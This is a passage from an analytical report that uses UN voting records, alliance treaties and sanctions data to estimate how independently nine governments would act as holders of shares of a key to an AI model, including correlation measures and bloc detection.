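This makes A awkward for key custody. A holder that copies another every time adds no independent judgement, whether the pair refuses one request in ten or one in two, but A would be much lower in the first case. A does have an advantage over κ when refusals are very rare. Suppose two states each vote no on 2 of 100 resolutions. If they vote no on the same two, κ is 1. If they share only one, κ is 0.49, and if they share neither, κ is −0.02. Changing where two votes fall therefore moves κ from about zero to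 1, while A moves only between about zero and 0.08, which better reflects how little the data can show.

Miller also publishes scores for every pair of states in *Downloadable Dyadic Foreign Policy Similarity Data Sets*, including A, π and κ for Assembly votes. The scores end in 2022, so anyone who wants to include the American switches of 2025 would have to calculate new ones.

### Resolutions that pass without a vote

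All these measures normally use recorded votes, which are a minority of the Assembly's decisions. According to Häge and Hug, the share of resolutions that went to a roll call varied between roughly 10% and almost 50% from 1945 to 2011, and the rest passed by consensus. Recorded votes therefore over-represent disputes, by an amount that changes from year to year. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, built a new database partly because existing ones omit consensus decisions and cover failed drafts inconsistently.

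Häge and Hug's correction counts every consensus decision as a yes vote from every member. They illustrate it with invented votes for the United States and the Soviet Union. In each of two years, the pair casts the same votes on ten resolutions, but two of the ten pass by consensus in the first year and four in the second.

| Treatment of consensus decisions | Disagreement (D₀) | S | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
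| Included (either year) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Excluded, first year | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Excluded, second year | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Without the correction, the two countries seem to become less aligned even when their own votes stay the same and only the number of other states agreeing to the same texts changes.

Häge and Hug argue that consensus decisions are not necessarily trivial. They cite the US State Department's lists of important decisions, which have included consensus decisions since 1988, beginning with a resolution on Afghanistan. For long periods, the lists contained more consensus decisions than votes. A state may join a consensus under pressure or to avoid visibly losing, but they argue that it may vote yes openly for the same reasons.

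They then reran Alesina and Dollar's (2000) study of foreign aid, which had found that the United States gave more to countries that voted with it. The estimated effect was negative, though not statistically significant, with S and only recorded votes, but positive and significant with κ and consensus decisions included. The result therefore depends heavily on the measure, but recovering the earlier finding does not show which measure is right, because that finding may itself have been wrong. Häge and Hug also found that the positive effect did not hold up under other checks, and they concluded that there is little evidence, if any, that Assembly voting affects aid.

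This correction makes sense for comparing foreign policies in general, but it creates a new problem for measuring whether decisions move together. Suppose a fifth of resolutions are disputed, and two states decide each of those by separate coin tosses, while every state votes yes on the rest. Each of the two then votes yes 90% of the time, and they disagree 10% of the time. If they voted independently at that rate, they would disagree 18% of the time, so κ = 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. On the disputed resolutions alone, κ is zero. The 0.44 arises because both states respond to the same difference between popular and disputed texts.

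Leaving out consensus decisions only partly solves this, because a single objector can force a recorded vote on something nearly every other state supports. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) lists a March 2026 vote on an International Coffee Day, which passed 150 to 1 with one abstention. About 97% of pairs of voting states agreed on it. Two weeks later, a declaration on the trafficking of enslaved Africans passed 123 to 3 with 52 abstentions, and about 56% of pairs agreed.

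A better baseline would allow for the popularity of each text as well as the habits of each state. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025) does this for 695 members and 1,890 bills. In its chance model, the probability that member i supports bill k is

pᵢₖ = xᵢyₖ / (1 + xᵢyₖ)

where x is larger for members who support many bills and y is larger for bills with many supporters. The study links two members only if they supported the same bills significantly more often than these probabilities predict. Two members who both back a bill that nearly everyone backs have done almost nothing to earn a link. In the coin-toss example, this kind of baseline would predict full agreement on four fifths of the resolutions and 50% on the rest, or 90% overall, which is exactly what the two states show. Nothing remains to suggest a connection between them.

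### Absences and sponsorship

In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to set up a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. The other 72 of the 193 members had no recorded position.

Such gaps are normal. Häge and Hug report that about 89% of their similarity scores rest on fewer resolutions than the Assembly adopted that year, because one state or both missed some meetings. Researchers treat the gaps in incompatible ways. Suppose two states vote yes on everything they attend, and one of them misses 20 of 100 votes:

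- *Taxonomies of Networks* divides the matches by all resolutions the Assembly voted on, so the pair would score 80%.
- *Data compression for fast dimension reduction and clustering of high-dimensional discrete data* (2026) treats an absence as missing. On the 80 votes that remain, the pair agrees every time.
- *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) codes absences and abstentions alike as 0, with yes as 1 and no as −1, and compares states by the cosine of the angle between their voting records. The pair would score 0.89.

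Treating absences as missing is most defensible when they are accidental, as when a small mission has nobody free to attend. It is less defensible when a government stays away to avoid offending someone, because the absence is then a deliberate response to the vote. In a quorum, a holder that does not respond withholds its share, whatever the reason, just as if it had refused. For the example panel, it is therefore worth calculating agreement twice, once without the absences and once with absences, abstentions and noes all counted as "not yes". If the nine states rarely miss votes, the two results should be close.

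States can sponsor a draft before the Assembly decides on it, including drafts that later pass by consensus, so the list of sponsors can separate governments that promoted a text from those that merely went along. *Beyond roll-call voting* studies the dynamics of sponsorship for this reason, and *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) uses the lists to estimate states' positions. Unlike voting the same way, sponsoring a draft together usually takes some contact between governments.

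Agreement on sponsorship also needs correcting for chance, since most states do not sponsor most drafts. Suppose two states each sponsor 30 of 300 drafts, 12 of them in common. They match on 264 drafts, or 88%, almost entirely because neither sponsored them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ is 0.33. The number of joint sponsorships is more informative, since independent choices would have produced about 3 rather than 12. Joint sponsorship is evidence that diplomats worked together on a text, but two governments can do that without being willing to withhold a key together.

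### Similar positions and linked decisions

Nearby ideal points don't show that two states' votes are correlated, so they can't replace these measures. The ideal-point model gives each state its own random error, and knowing one state's error reveals nothing about the other's. Two states at exactly 2.2 would therefore cast different votes on the previous section's invented resolution about 38% of the time, and the correlation between their votes on it would be zero.

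Across many resolutions a correlation does appear, because the resolutions themselves differ. But it depends on where the states are, not just on the distance between them. Imagine an agenda with no abstentions in which half the resolutions appeal to states high on the line (β = 1) and half repel them (β = −1), with every cutpoint at zero. The correlation between two states' votes is then

(2Φ(θ₁) − 1)(2Φ(θ₂) − 1)

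| Positions | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two states at the same point in the middle of the line cast unrelated votes, because their position doesn't incline them towards yes or no on either kind of resolution. Two states that are both high on the line vote together much more reliably, even when they are a standard deviation apart. Any formula that converts distance directly into correlation would rank these pairs in the wrong order.

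Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high or low. Two states that vote yes on everything agree 100% of the time, but κ and the correlation are undefined for them because both would require dividing zero by zero. Neither state ever changes its vote, so there is no way to tell whether the other would follow. The vote on the AI panel partly shares this problem. Apart from the United States, every holder on the example panel that took part must have voted yes, so a single popular resolution could add up to 28 matching pairs, including pairs of rivals. Agreement can also be zero when votes are closely related. If one state abstains whenever another votes yes, and votes no whenever the other abstains, their votes never match, but the correlation is perfect because the first state is always one step stricter.

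The later calculation of the effective number needs the pairwise correlation ρ. With a and b again as the two states' shares of yes, and everything else counted as "not yes",

ρ = (P(both yes) − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With two possible answers, κ can be written with the same difference on top:

κ = 2(P(both yes) − ab) / (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

When two states vote yes equally often, κ and ρ are equal, so the pair that agrees on 92% of resolutions also has a ρ of 0.56. Otherwise κ is closer to zero. In Häge's example with shares of 30% and 70%, κ is 0.31 and ρ is 0.43. Using published κ scores as correlations would therefore make some pairs look more independent than they are.

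ρ also depends on which decisions are counted. Including routine requests that every holder approves would raise it, just as including consensus decisions does, without making the panel any less safe. ρ should therefore be measured over requests that at least some holders might refuse, and contested resolutions are the nearest equivalent in the Assembly's record. If ρ were 0.56 over such requests and two holders each refused 10% of them, both would refuse 6% of the time, compared with 1% if they decided independently. That figure applies only to withholding approval, because an Assembly vote is a public act that any government can take alone.

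## Alliance treaties and sanctions coalitions as evidence of joint action

Alliance treaties and sanctions commit a government to more than a UN General Assembly vote does. An ally promises to help another state, often in a war, and a state that imposes sanctions gives up some trade. Unlike votes, both therefore provide evidence about joint action that requires sacrifice, although neither involves a key to an AI model.

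### What allies promise

The fullest record of military alliances is the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project, or ATOP. Version 5.1, distributed by QoG, a data service at the University of Gothenburg, covers 1815 to 2018. ATOP includes formal agreements between independent states to cooperate militarily in response to actual or possible conflict. Its coders record which of five pledges each treaty contains. A treaty can contain several, so the shares below, from Miller's *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, add up to more than 100%.

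| Pledge | What the state promises | Share of alliances | Bearing on key-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Active military support if someone attacks a partner's territory or sovereignty | About 35% | Withholding and improper release |
| Offence | Active military support in other circumstances | Just over 10% | Mainly improper release |
| Neutrality | Not to join or help a partner's enemy in a conflict | 16% | Release aimed at the partner becomes less likely |
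| Non-aggression | Not to use force against a partner | 56% | Very little on either |
| Consultation | To confer with a partner in a crisis | 49% | Withholding, weakly |

Coders classify a treaty's obligations by its wording. Under the rules that QoG reproduces, a promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all counts as a defence pledge. A declaration of perpetual friendship does not count as a non-aggression pledge, because QoG's *Non-Aggression Obligation* requires an active promise to avoid force or to settle all disputes peacefully.

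The last column is a judgement about keys and has no counterpart in ATOP. Two states with a defence pact have a reason to act together to cut off an attacker's access to a model. If one of them were losing a war, they might also be tempted to unlock the model without the other holders' consent. An offence pledge is the closest a treaty comes to an agreement on improper release, because the parties commit to act without waiting for an attack. Such pledges are rare, and Miller recalls that many date from the wars of Italian and German unification.

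Miller's main objection is that NATO, which people picture when they hear the word "alliance", is unusual. In the ATOP dataset, 86% of alliances have only two members and most contain no defence pledge. Governments often sign a pact because they distrust each other. Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, for example, formed the League of Three Emperors in 1873, seven years after Prussia and Austria fought a war.

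Russia is Miller's clearest case. It has belonged to 157 alliances since 1815, compared with 91 for France and 69 for Britain. Miller lists 61 that were in force in 2000 or began later. Of these, 54 contain a non-aggression pledge, and only 10 contain a defence pledge, all with other former Soviet states. The 61 include a 2018 treaty with Belize and a 1997 pact with Ukraine, which still counted as in force when the data ended in 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

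Miller sees no sound way to rank the pledges, so he advises researchers to record only whether two states have any alliance. That is reasonable for comparing whole lists of allies, but it would be a poor guide to the example panel, because it would treat Russia and the United States as allies in the same sense as Japan and the United States. Russia has a non-aggression pact with the United States and a consultation pact with France, both from 1992, and its pacts with India (1993) and China (2001) contain both pledges.

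Counting only defence pledges gives a more plausible picture, with links between five of the panel's 36 pairs. NATO links the United States, Britain and France, and a bilateral treaty links the United States and Japan. Britain and France have no such treaty with Japan. The Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact for the Americas, links the United States and Brazil, though few people would expect that link to matter much in a dispute over an AI model.

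Treaty data can also understate alignment, so a missing treaty is weak evidence that two holders would decide separately. ATOP records no alliance of any kind between Israel and the United States after 1991, although Miller considers their growing similarity evident. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* calls Israel and Taiwan "quasi-allies" of the United States, with deeply entangled defence ties but no formal American commitment to defend them. Saudi Arabia's long security relationship with Washington raises the same difficulty on the panel. *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)* (Kinne 2020) partly fills this gap by recording defence agreements that fall outside formal alliances.

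### How often allies keep their promises

A state may break even a clear defence pledge. Researchers' estimates of how often states keep such pledges in war range from 14% to about 75%.

Studies of alliance reliability all use roughly the same method, which Storm (2023) reviews in *Measuring alliance reliability* for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Researchers take a list of wars, find the states at war that had allies, and check what each ally did. The earliest studies measured only whether the ally joined the war. By that test, allies honoured 23% of alliances in Siverson and King's study and 27% in Sabrosky's.

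Many alliance treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight. Leeds, Mitchell and Long (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, therefore read the treaties and counted an alliance as honoured if the ally did what it had promised in the circumstances the treaty covered. This raised the share honoured to 74.5%. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) again put it at about 75%.

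An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose 100 alliances have a member at war. In 30 of them, the partner had promised to fight, and 15 of those partners do. In the other 70, the partner had promised only neutrality. Of those partners, 50 stay neutral, 10 fight alongside their ally anyway and 10 join the enemy. The early studies would report 25%, because 25 partners joined their ally's war. Leeds and colleagues would count 75 promises as kept, since they also accept an ally that fights after promising only neutrality. The most useful figure for key-holders is the 50% of partners that fought after promising to do so.

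Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found a fulfilment rate of 50%, which differed sharply between periods. Storm reports their figure for defence pacts as 41.18% and also cites 13.95%, evidently for the years after 1945. She counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. The percentages fit those counts exactly if allies honoured their pacts in 36 of the 59 earlier tests (61%) and 6 of the 43 later ones.

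The newest estimate is higher. Using several coding rules, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) found in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries.

| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King: the ally joined the war | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Sabrosky: the ally joined the war | 1816–1965 | 27% |
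| Leeds and colleagues: the ally did what the treaty required | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann: same rule | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann: defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann: defence pacts only | 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues: several rules | Two centuries | About 67% |

The low rate after 1945 is probably due more to the method than to how allies behaved. The data include only wars between states that killed at least 500 people in battle within a year. An ally counts as having fought only if it lost at least 100 soldiers or sent at least 1,000. Weapons, bases and smaller deployments do not count. NATO's only use of its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is missing because the attacker was not a state.

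Selection matters even more. War tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. An alliance that deters every attacker is never tested, so the data over-represent weak alliances. Consistent with this, Nieman and Gibler found that regional danger best predicts whether allies keep their commitments, with more violations in more dangerous regions. Once they accounted for that danger, democracies were no more reliable than other states.

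The rates can be misleading, as the American record shows. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the United States as not having honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945, but Storm checked the cases and found only five real tests. Two came from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Two more came from the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. In 1958 the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships but did not join the war. It is debatable whether even this response violated the commitment, because most American bilateral defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". A record of zero out of five is almost no evidence about whether Britain and the United States would use their keys together.

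A single war can also trigger several alliances, and each then counts as a separate test. Chiba and colleagues report that a few closely related cases account for the low post-war rate among multilateral alliances. The 43 tests after 1945 therefore provide less information than 43 unrelated ones would.

It would be convenient to turn these rates into correlations. Suppose two holders each refuse 20% of requests, and let c be the chance that one refuses when the other does. Dividing the earlier formula for both refusing by p gives c = p + ρ(1 − p), so

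ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

ρ would be 0.69 if c were 75%, 0.38 if c were 50%, and about −0.08 if c were 14%. The published rates are thus consistent with anything from close coordination to slight opposition. Estimating a correlation also requires knowing how often a state joins a war when it has no treaty with either side, which the published rates don't show. If that happened 2% of the time, even a 14% rate among allies would show a strong link.

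Reliability studies suggest that allies will often make real sacrifices for each other, as an improper release would require. But withholding a key share demands much less than sending 1,000 troops, so the rates in these studies probably understate how readily allies would block a model together. The rates could overstate how readily allies would release a model in secret, because a government that breaks a defence treaty damages its reputation, while one that refuses to join a secret breach of a custody agreement is keeping its word.

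### What sanctions cost and where to find them

Sanctions are more like withholding a key than wars are. A state that imposes sanctions refuses trade, finance or travel, and usually loses something by doing so.

*Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) estimated that cost for the coalition against Russia by comparing 42 sanctioning countries with simulated paths based on 84 countries that never joined. After adjusting for the gap between the two in 2019–2021, consumer prices in the sanctioning countries were about 7.5% higher in 2022–2024, but there was no robust sign of lower output per person. Without that adjustment, prices were only about 2% above the simulated path, which implies that they had been roughly 5% below it in 2019–2021. The estimate also includes Russian supply cuts and other effects of the war, so sanctions alone may have cost less.

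Joining sanctions despite such costs is stronger evidence of a state's willingness to act with others than voting yes. Staying out is harder to interpret, since two governments might independently refuse because joining would be expensive for each of them. Among the sanctioning countries, prices rose by a further 2.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of prior dependence on Russian energy.

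The broadest source on who sanctions whom is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fifth release covers 1950 to 2025 and contains 1,794 cases. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fourth release, which had 1,547 cases and ended in 2023. That release came in two versions, one organised by case and one by pairs of states. The version organised by pairs suits an analysis of key-holders better. *The global sanctions data base-Release 3* (Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2023) added a variable that separates unilateral from multilateral sanctions.

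The fifth release also gives the months in which sanctions began and ended, where its compilers could find them. If one state regularly imposes sanctions a month after another, it is probably following the other's lead. If both act in the same month, they may have coordinated or reacted separately to the same event. A companion dataset classifies the 1,072 cases with financial measures into six kinds, including exclusion from payment networks such as SWIFT.

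Two older datasets include threatened as well as imposed sanctions. The University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* contains 325 threats and impositions by the European Union, the United States, the United Nations or combinations of them between 1989 and 2015. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* describes a wider collection for those years. Threats are useful because a coalition whose threat succeeds doesn't need to impose sanctions, so a record of impositions alone would miss it. Similarly, a group of key holders might win a concession by warning that it would withhold its shares.

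Other trackers are more current but count different things. By May 2026, a Global Trade Alert thread that leaves out Russia and the Middle East had logged 104 interventions by 34 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* merges official lists and in mid-November 2026 contained 73,920 targets, mostly people, organisations and ships. Overlap between two states' lists could show how closely they follow each other within a programme. However, the number of targets does not measure how many separate foreign-policy decisions a state has made, because one decision could cover 500 ships.

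All of this evidence bears mainly on withholding, since it records public refusals. It reveals little about whether the same governments would secretly use something they had agreed to lock.

### The panel's record

The table below covers four sanctions programmes and eight members of the panel, omitting Russia, the target of the first two programmes. For those two, Rios and colleagues coded whether each country had its own sanctions law or had formally aligned with someone else's. The third row covers the human-rights and anti-corruption programmes that the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Australia run, as described in REDRESS's *Human Rights and Anti-Corruption Sanctions Mid-Year Update* (2026). The fourth covers the long-standing American embargo on Cuba, which none of the other seven has joined. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update July 27 2026* (2026) describes recent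 American additions to the embargo, made under an executive order of May 2026, that aim to isolate the Cuban government financially.

| Programme | US | UK | France | Japan | China | India | Brazil | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, from 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Russia, from 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Human rights and corruption | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
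| Cuba | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Agreement between two states can be the share of all rows on which they match or, of the programmes that at least one of them joined, the share that both joined.

| Pair | Matching rows | Joined by both, out of those joined by either |
|---|---|---|
| UK and France | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| US and UK | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| UK and Japan | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
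| US and Japan | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Japan and China | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| China and India | 4 of 4 | Neither joined any |

As with sponsorship, counting matching rows treats shared inaction as agreement. By that measure, Japan is as close to China as to the United States, and China and India appear to agree perfectly. The second measure counts only joint action. It is undefined for China and India, as it should be, because four programmes that both stayed out of cannot show whether they would act together.

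Four rows are far too few for a real estimate, and the result depends on which sanctions programmes are included. Adding more American programmes that nobody else joined would lower the measured agreement between the United States and its allies. Adding the UN sanctions on North Korea, which bind all UN members, would give all 36 pairs on the panel one more joint action without showing that any of them had coordinated. The two Russian rows also record much the same choice, since no panel member joined or left the coalition in 2022, although those already in it accepted far wider restrictions.

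A "yes" in the table can also cover very different levels of effort. According to *2025 Sanctions Year in Review*, from the compliance company Castellum.ai, the United States added 584 Russia-related names to its lists in the last 20 days of Joe Biden's presidency and 56 under Donald Trump in the rest of 2025. In May 2026 the US Treasury issued a new version of a licence that permits some transactions its Russia programmes would otherwise forbid, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update May 27 2026* (2026). REDRESS found that American use of the main human-rights programme had fallen to its lowest annual level on record. The United States would still get three yeses alongside Britain and France, but its recent behaviour gives less reason to expect the three to act together than the table suggests.

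Rios and colleagues also recorded which countries gave or pledged lethal weapons directly to Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France did, while Japan did not. Sending weapons takes more commitment than imposing sanctions because it is an active step that carries some risk of retaliation, so it is better evidence of which states might take part in a release. However, these states acted publicly to support a country under attack, and few improper releases would have a purpose that is as easy to defend.

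### When 27 governments make one decision

France's entries in the table reflect joint EU decisions. All 27 member governments must agree in the Council to the EU's foreign-policy sanctions, and the resulting law binds them all. Rios and colleagues therefore give all 27 the same starting year, 2014. EU members are 27 of the 43 countries they code as sanctioning Russia, so counting countries greatly overstates the number of independent choices.

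Britain belonged to the EU in 2014, so its first match with France also came from a joint EU decision. By 2022 it had left and had to choose for itself. The second match is therefore much better evidence that British and French policies move together.

Arms deliveries show differences between EU governments that the common rule hides. Each government decided for itself whether to send weapons, and 22 did. Austria, Cyprus, Hungary, Ireland and Malta did not. Hungary and Poland look identical on sanctions, but Poland was among the few countries already sending weapons before 2022, while Hungary sent none.

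Unanimity makes joint action hard to start, because one government can stop it. If the EU held a share as a bloc and needed every member's consent to use it, and each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the EU would withhold its share 24% of the time. States attempting an improper release could not rely on the EU to take part, but the EU would also often obstruct proper use.

The effect reverses when the joint decision is to refuse. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia have run for fixed periods, usually six months, and lapse unless the members renew them, so one dissatisfied government can threaten to end a policy that the other 26 support. A group of EU states that had agreed to withhold their shares on similar terms would appear united between renewals but could break up at the next one.

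Some states outside the EU follow its sanctions although they have no vote in the Council, and they can decline to do so. Rios and colleagues count formal alignment as participation, drawing partly on Council declarations that list which outside countries had aligned. Their data include Albania, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway and Switzerland from 2014, Bosnia and Herzegovina from 2022, and Moldova from 2023. If a panel gave shares to both France and a country that routinely aligned with the EU, that country would often sign when France did.

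South Korea, Singapore and New Zealand also joined the sanctions on Russia in 2022, through national measures. No common institution required them to act together. Russia's full-scale invasion was a common shock, and several governments separately responded to it in the same way.

### Compliance under threat

A state can also get others to agree by threatening them. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign companies or banks that deal with the sanctioned country. Montes notes that researchers now use "extraterritorial" for sanctions on parties outside the target country that help it evade restrictions. Montes adds that these parties may react differently from the main targets because they can anticipate the penalty.

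The threat of secondary sanctions reaches states that never joined the coalition. *2025 Sanctions Year in Review* advised compliance teams to prepare for secondary sanctions risk in banking and trade through China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. China and India are on the example panel, and the table lists "no" for both throughout. If their banks turn away Russian customers for fear of losing access to the dollar, they help enforce a policy that their governments reject, and a record of formal participation will not include that help.

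For key custody this matters because a threat can link holders that have nothing else in common. Suppose a powerful state threatens penalties over 30% of requests to use the model. Two other holders each withhold their share 90% of the time under threat and 10% of the time otherwise, and neither pays any attention to the other. Each then withholds on 34% of requests overall, and both do so on 25%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would withhold on only about 12%. From the formula,

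ρ = (0.25 − 0.34²) / (0.34 × 0.66) ≈ 0.60

That correlation is as high as one might expect between close allies, although these two states could be rivals. It comes entirely from the threat, since it is zero both among the requests that attract a threat and among those that do not. An analyst who saw only the overall figure might put the two states in one bloc and predict that they would resist the threatening state together, but they would be most likely to give way when threatened.

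The estimates should therefore treat voluntary and coerced coalitions separately. Allies that choose to impose sanctions will probably cooperate on other matters too. States coerced into sanctions may drop them as soon as the threat ends or they find another way to make payments. If the state making the threat also holds a share, one decision by its government could lead to its own refusal and several others.

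Coercion is a less dependable way to obtain an improper release. A threat could in principle force other holders to contribute their shares, but any unwilling participant could reveal the breach.

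## Combining the evidence into correlations and blocs

The voting evidence is a percentage of resolutions, the treaty evidence is a list of pledges, and the sanctions evidence is a few joint programmes. Calculating how many independent decisions the panel makes requires a single number for each of its 36 pairs of states. These numbers are pairwise correlations, ρ, and they go in a square table with a row and a column for each state. The evidence supports a table for withholding shares much better than one for improper release.

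### Choosing the period and the issues

The choice of resolutions can change a pair's score more than any later step. Andersson's *Friends Moving Apart?* found that the share of General Assembly votes on which China and Russia aligned fell from about 77% in 2018 to 67% in 2024. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The US-China rivalry and Latin American geopolitics* puts Russia's alignment with China at 96.9% on 31 selected resolutions. EU countries voted with the United States 91% of the time on the same 31, which the institute attributes to how it built the sample. Such a sample can show which camp a third country leans towards, but it can't test whether the camps are cohesive.

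Using every contested vote also introduces bias. The U.S. State Department notes that resolutions about Israel make up roughly 15% of those that go to a vote, so a government's agreement with Washington depends heavily on one subject.

Votes on military technology are closer to key custody, and China and Russia have disagreed on them. In 2024 China voted for a resolution on the responsible military use of AI and Russia voted against it. Russia also voted no on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. But two or three votes are too few for a usable correlation. A workable compromise is to base the main estimate on all contested votes since about 2018, then apply the two checks suggested earlier for ideal points, which are to use only arms control votes and to leave 2025 out for pairs that include the United States.

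### Putting the sources on one scale

The State Department publishes each country's "voting coincidence" with the United States. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations Member States Voting Records*, Britain cast the same vote as the United States on 58 of 86 contested votes in 2021 and the opposite vote on 17. Counting the other 11 as half matches gives 63.5 out of 86, which is the published figure of 74%. The same calculation gives 69% for France, which had 50 matching votes and 17 opposite votes.

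These percentages still need a correction for chance. The U.S. State Department reports an average coincidence of 48% across all countries in 2022, up seven points from 2021, so the 2021 average was 41%. If we treat that average as the agreement expected by chance, Britain's corrected score is 1 − 0.26/0.59, or 0.56, and France's is 0.47. This method is cruder than κ, which would use each pair's own voting habits, and the scores depend on the baseline. Britain's would be 0.61 with the 20-year average of 34%.

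Converting sanctions to a correlation requires counting the occasions when a state could have joined but did not. Of the four programmes tabulated earlier, the United States joined all four and Britain joined three. If there were six occasions for sanctions and only these four led to programmes, ρ would be 0.71. With ten occasions it would be 0.80, and with twenty 0.84. Nobody can say objectively how many occasions there were, and even if the number were known, a sample this small would leave wide uncertainty.

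Treaties are harder still, since a pledge has no frequency. One option is to use the published rates at which allies honour defence pacts, with the earlier formula and its 20% chance of refusal. An analyst can then take a weighted average:

ρ = w₁ρ(votes) + w₂ρ(treaty) + w₃ρ(sanctions), where the weights add up to 1

For the United States and Britain, with 0.56 for votes and 0.80 for sanctions, the results are:

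| Assumed rate of honouring pacts | ρ from the treaty | Equal weights | Half the weight on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | −0.08 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

For this pair, changing the weights changes the result by at most 0.03, while changing the treaty's assumed reliability changes it by up to 0.25. Weights would matter more for a pair whose sources disagree, such as two states that vote alike but have no treaty. An analyst can only try several sets of weights, because there is no record of decisions over AI keys from which to estimate the right ones.

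### Gaps and impossible tables

Some cells have no data, such as the sanctions figure for China and India. Entering zero would treat missing data as evidence that the two states act independently. It is safer to drop that source for that pair and spread its weight over the remaining sources.

A pair of countries with very little data needs different treatment, because the two can match every time by chance. Gülay (2026), in *Creeping Alliances in Foreign Policy Choices*, adds "pseudo-counts", or imaginary observations, when two countries have few votes in common. If an analyst adds two imaginary matches and two imaginary mismatches to every pair, a pair that matched on 3 of 3 occasions drops from 100% to 71%, while a pair that matched on 300 of 300 drops only to 99%.

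The completed table may contain correlations that cannot all be true at once. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.9, as do B and C, but the table gives A and C a correlation of zero. Because A and C both move closely with B, their correlation must be at least 0.9² − (1 − 0.9²), or 0.62. Such inconsistencies tend to arise when an analyst fills different cells from different years or sources.

The general test is whether the table has a negative eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the holders' decisions along one of several independent patterns, and a variance cannot be negative, so a table that has one is invalid. A simple repair is to multiply every correlation by the same factor, chosen small enough that the table passes. In the example, a factor of 0.78 is enough and reduces each 0.9 to about 0.70.

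Because decisions are yes-or-no, the holders' refusal rates also limit how correlated they can be, which the eigenvalue test does not check. If one holder refuses 10% of requests and another refuses 40%, the second must refuse many that the first approves, and their correlation cannot exceed 0.41.

A range is better than a single value for each cell because the estimates are uncertain. In 2024, only 95 of the Assembly's 342 draft resolutions required a vote, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. A correlation of 0.5 estimated from 95 unrelated votes would have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The real margin is wider because governments repeat last year's votes and because there is disagreement over sources and conversions.

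### How researchers find blocs

A table of correlations doesn't mark the boundaries between blocs. To find them, researchers usually treat the states as a network, with stronger links between states that agree more, and search for groups with unusually strong internal links.

Macon, Mucha and Porter (2010), in *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly*, did this for sessions from 1946 to 2008. Their method compares the number of agreements between two states with the number expected from how often each agrees with everyone. It then searches for the grouping that maximises the total excess within groups:

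excess = Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m

Here A is the number of agreements between states i and j, k is a state's total agreements with all other states, and 2m is the sum of those totals. The analyst chooses γ, which sets how much agreement two states need to count as close.

An invented example with four states shows how γ affects the grouping. The states form two pairs of partners. Partners agree on 90 resolutions, and every other pair agrees on 60. Each state's agreements total 210, and the four totals sum to 840, so the expected figure for each pair is 210 × 210/840, or 52.5. With γ = 1, every pair exceeds this threshold and all four states form one group. With γ = 1.2, the threshold rises to 63 and the states split into the two pairs of partners. With γ = 1.8, it rises to 94.5 and each state stands alone. Because the number of blocs depends partly on the analyst's choice of γ, Macon and colleagues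 looked for groups that persisted over a range of settings.

With γ = 1, the network split into two main groups after the Cold War, broadly North and South. From 1991 to 2008, the United States, Britain, France and Japan were in the northern group in every session, and China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were always in the southern one. Russia was not consistently in either. For the session that began in 2003, three ways of building the network each put the panel's members into different stable groups.

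| Links in the 2003 network | Panel members in a stable group | Panel members outside one |
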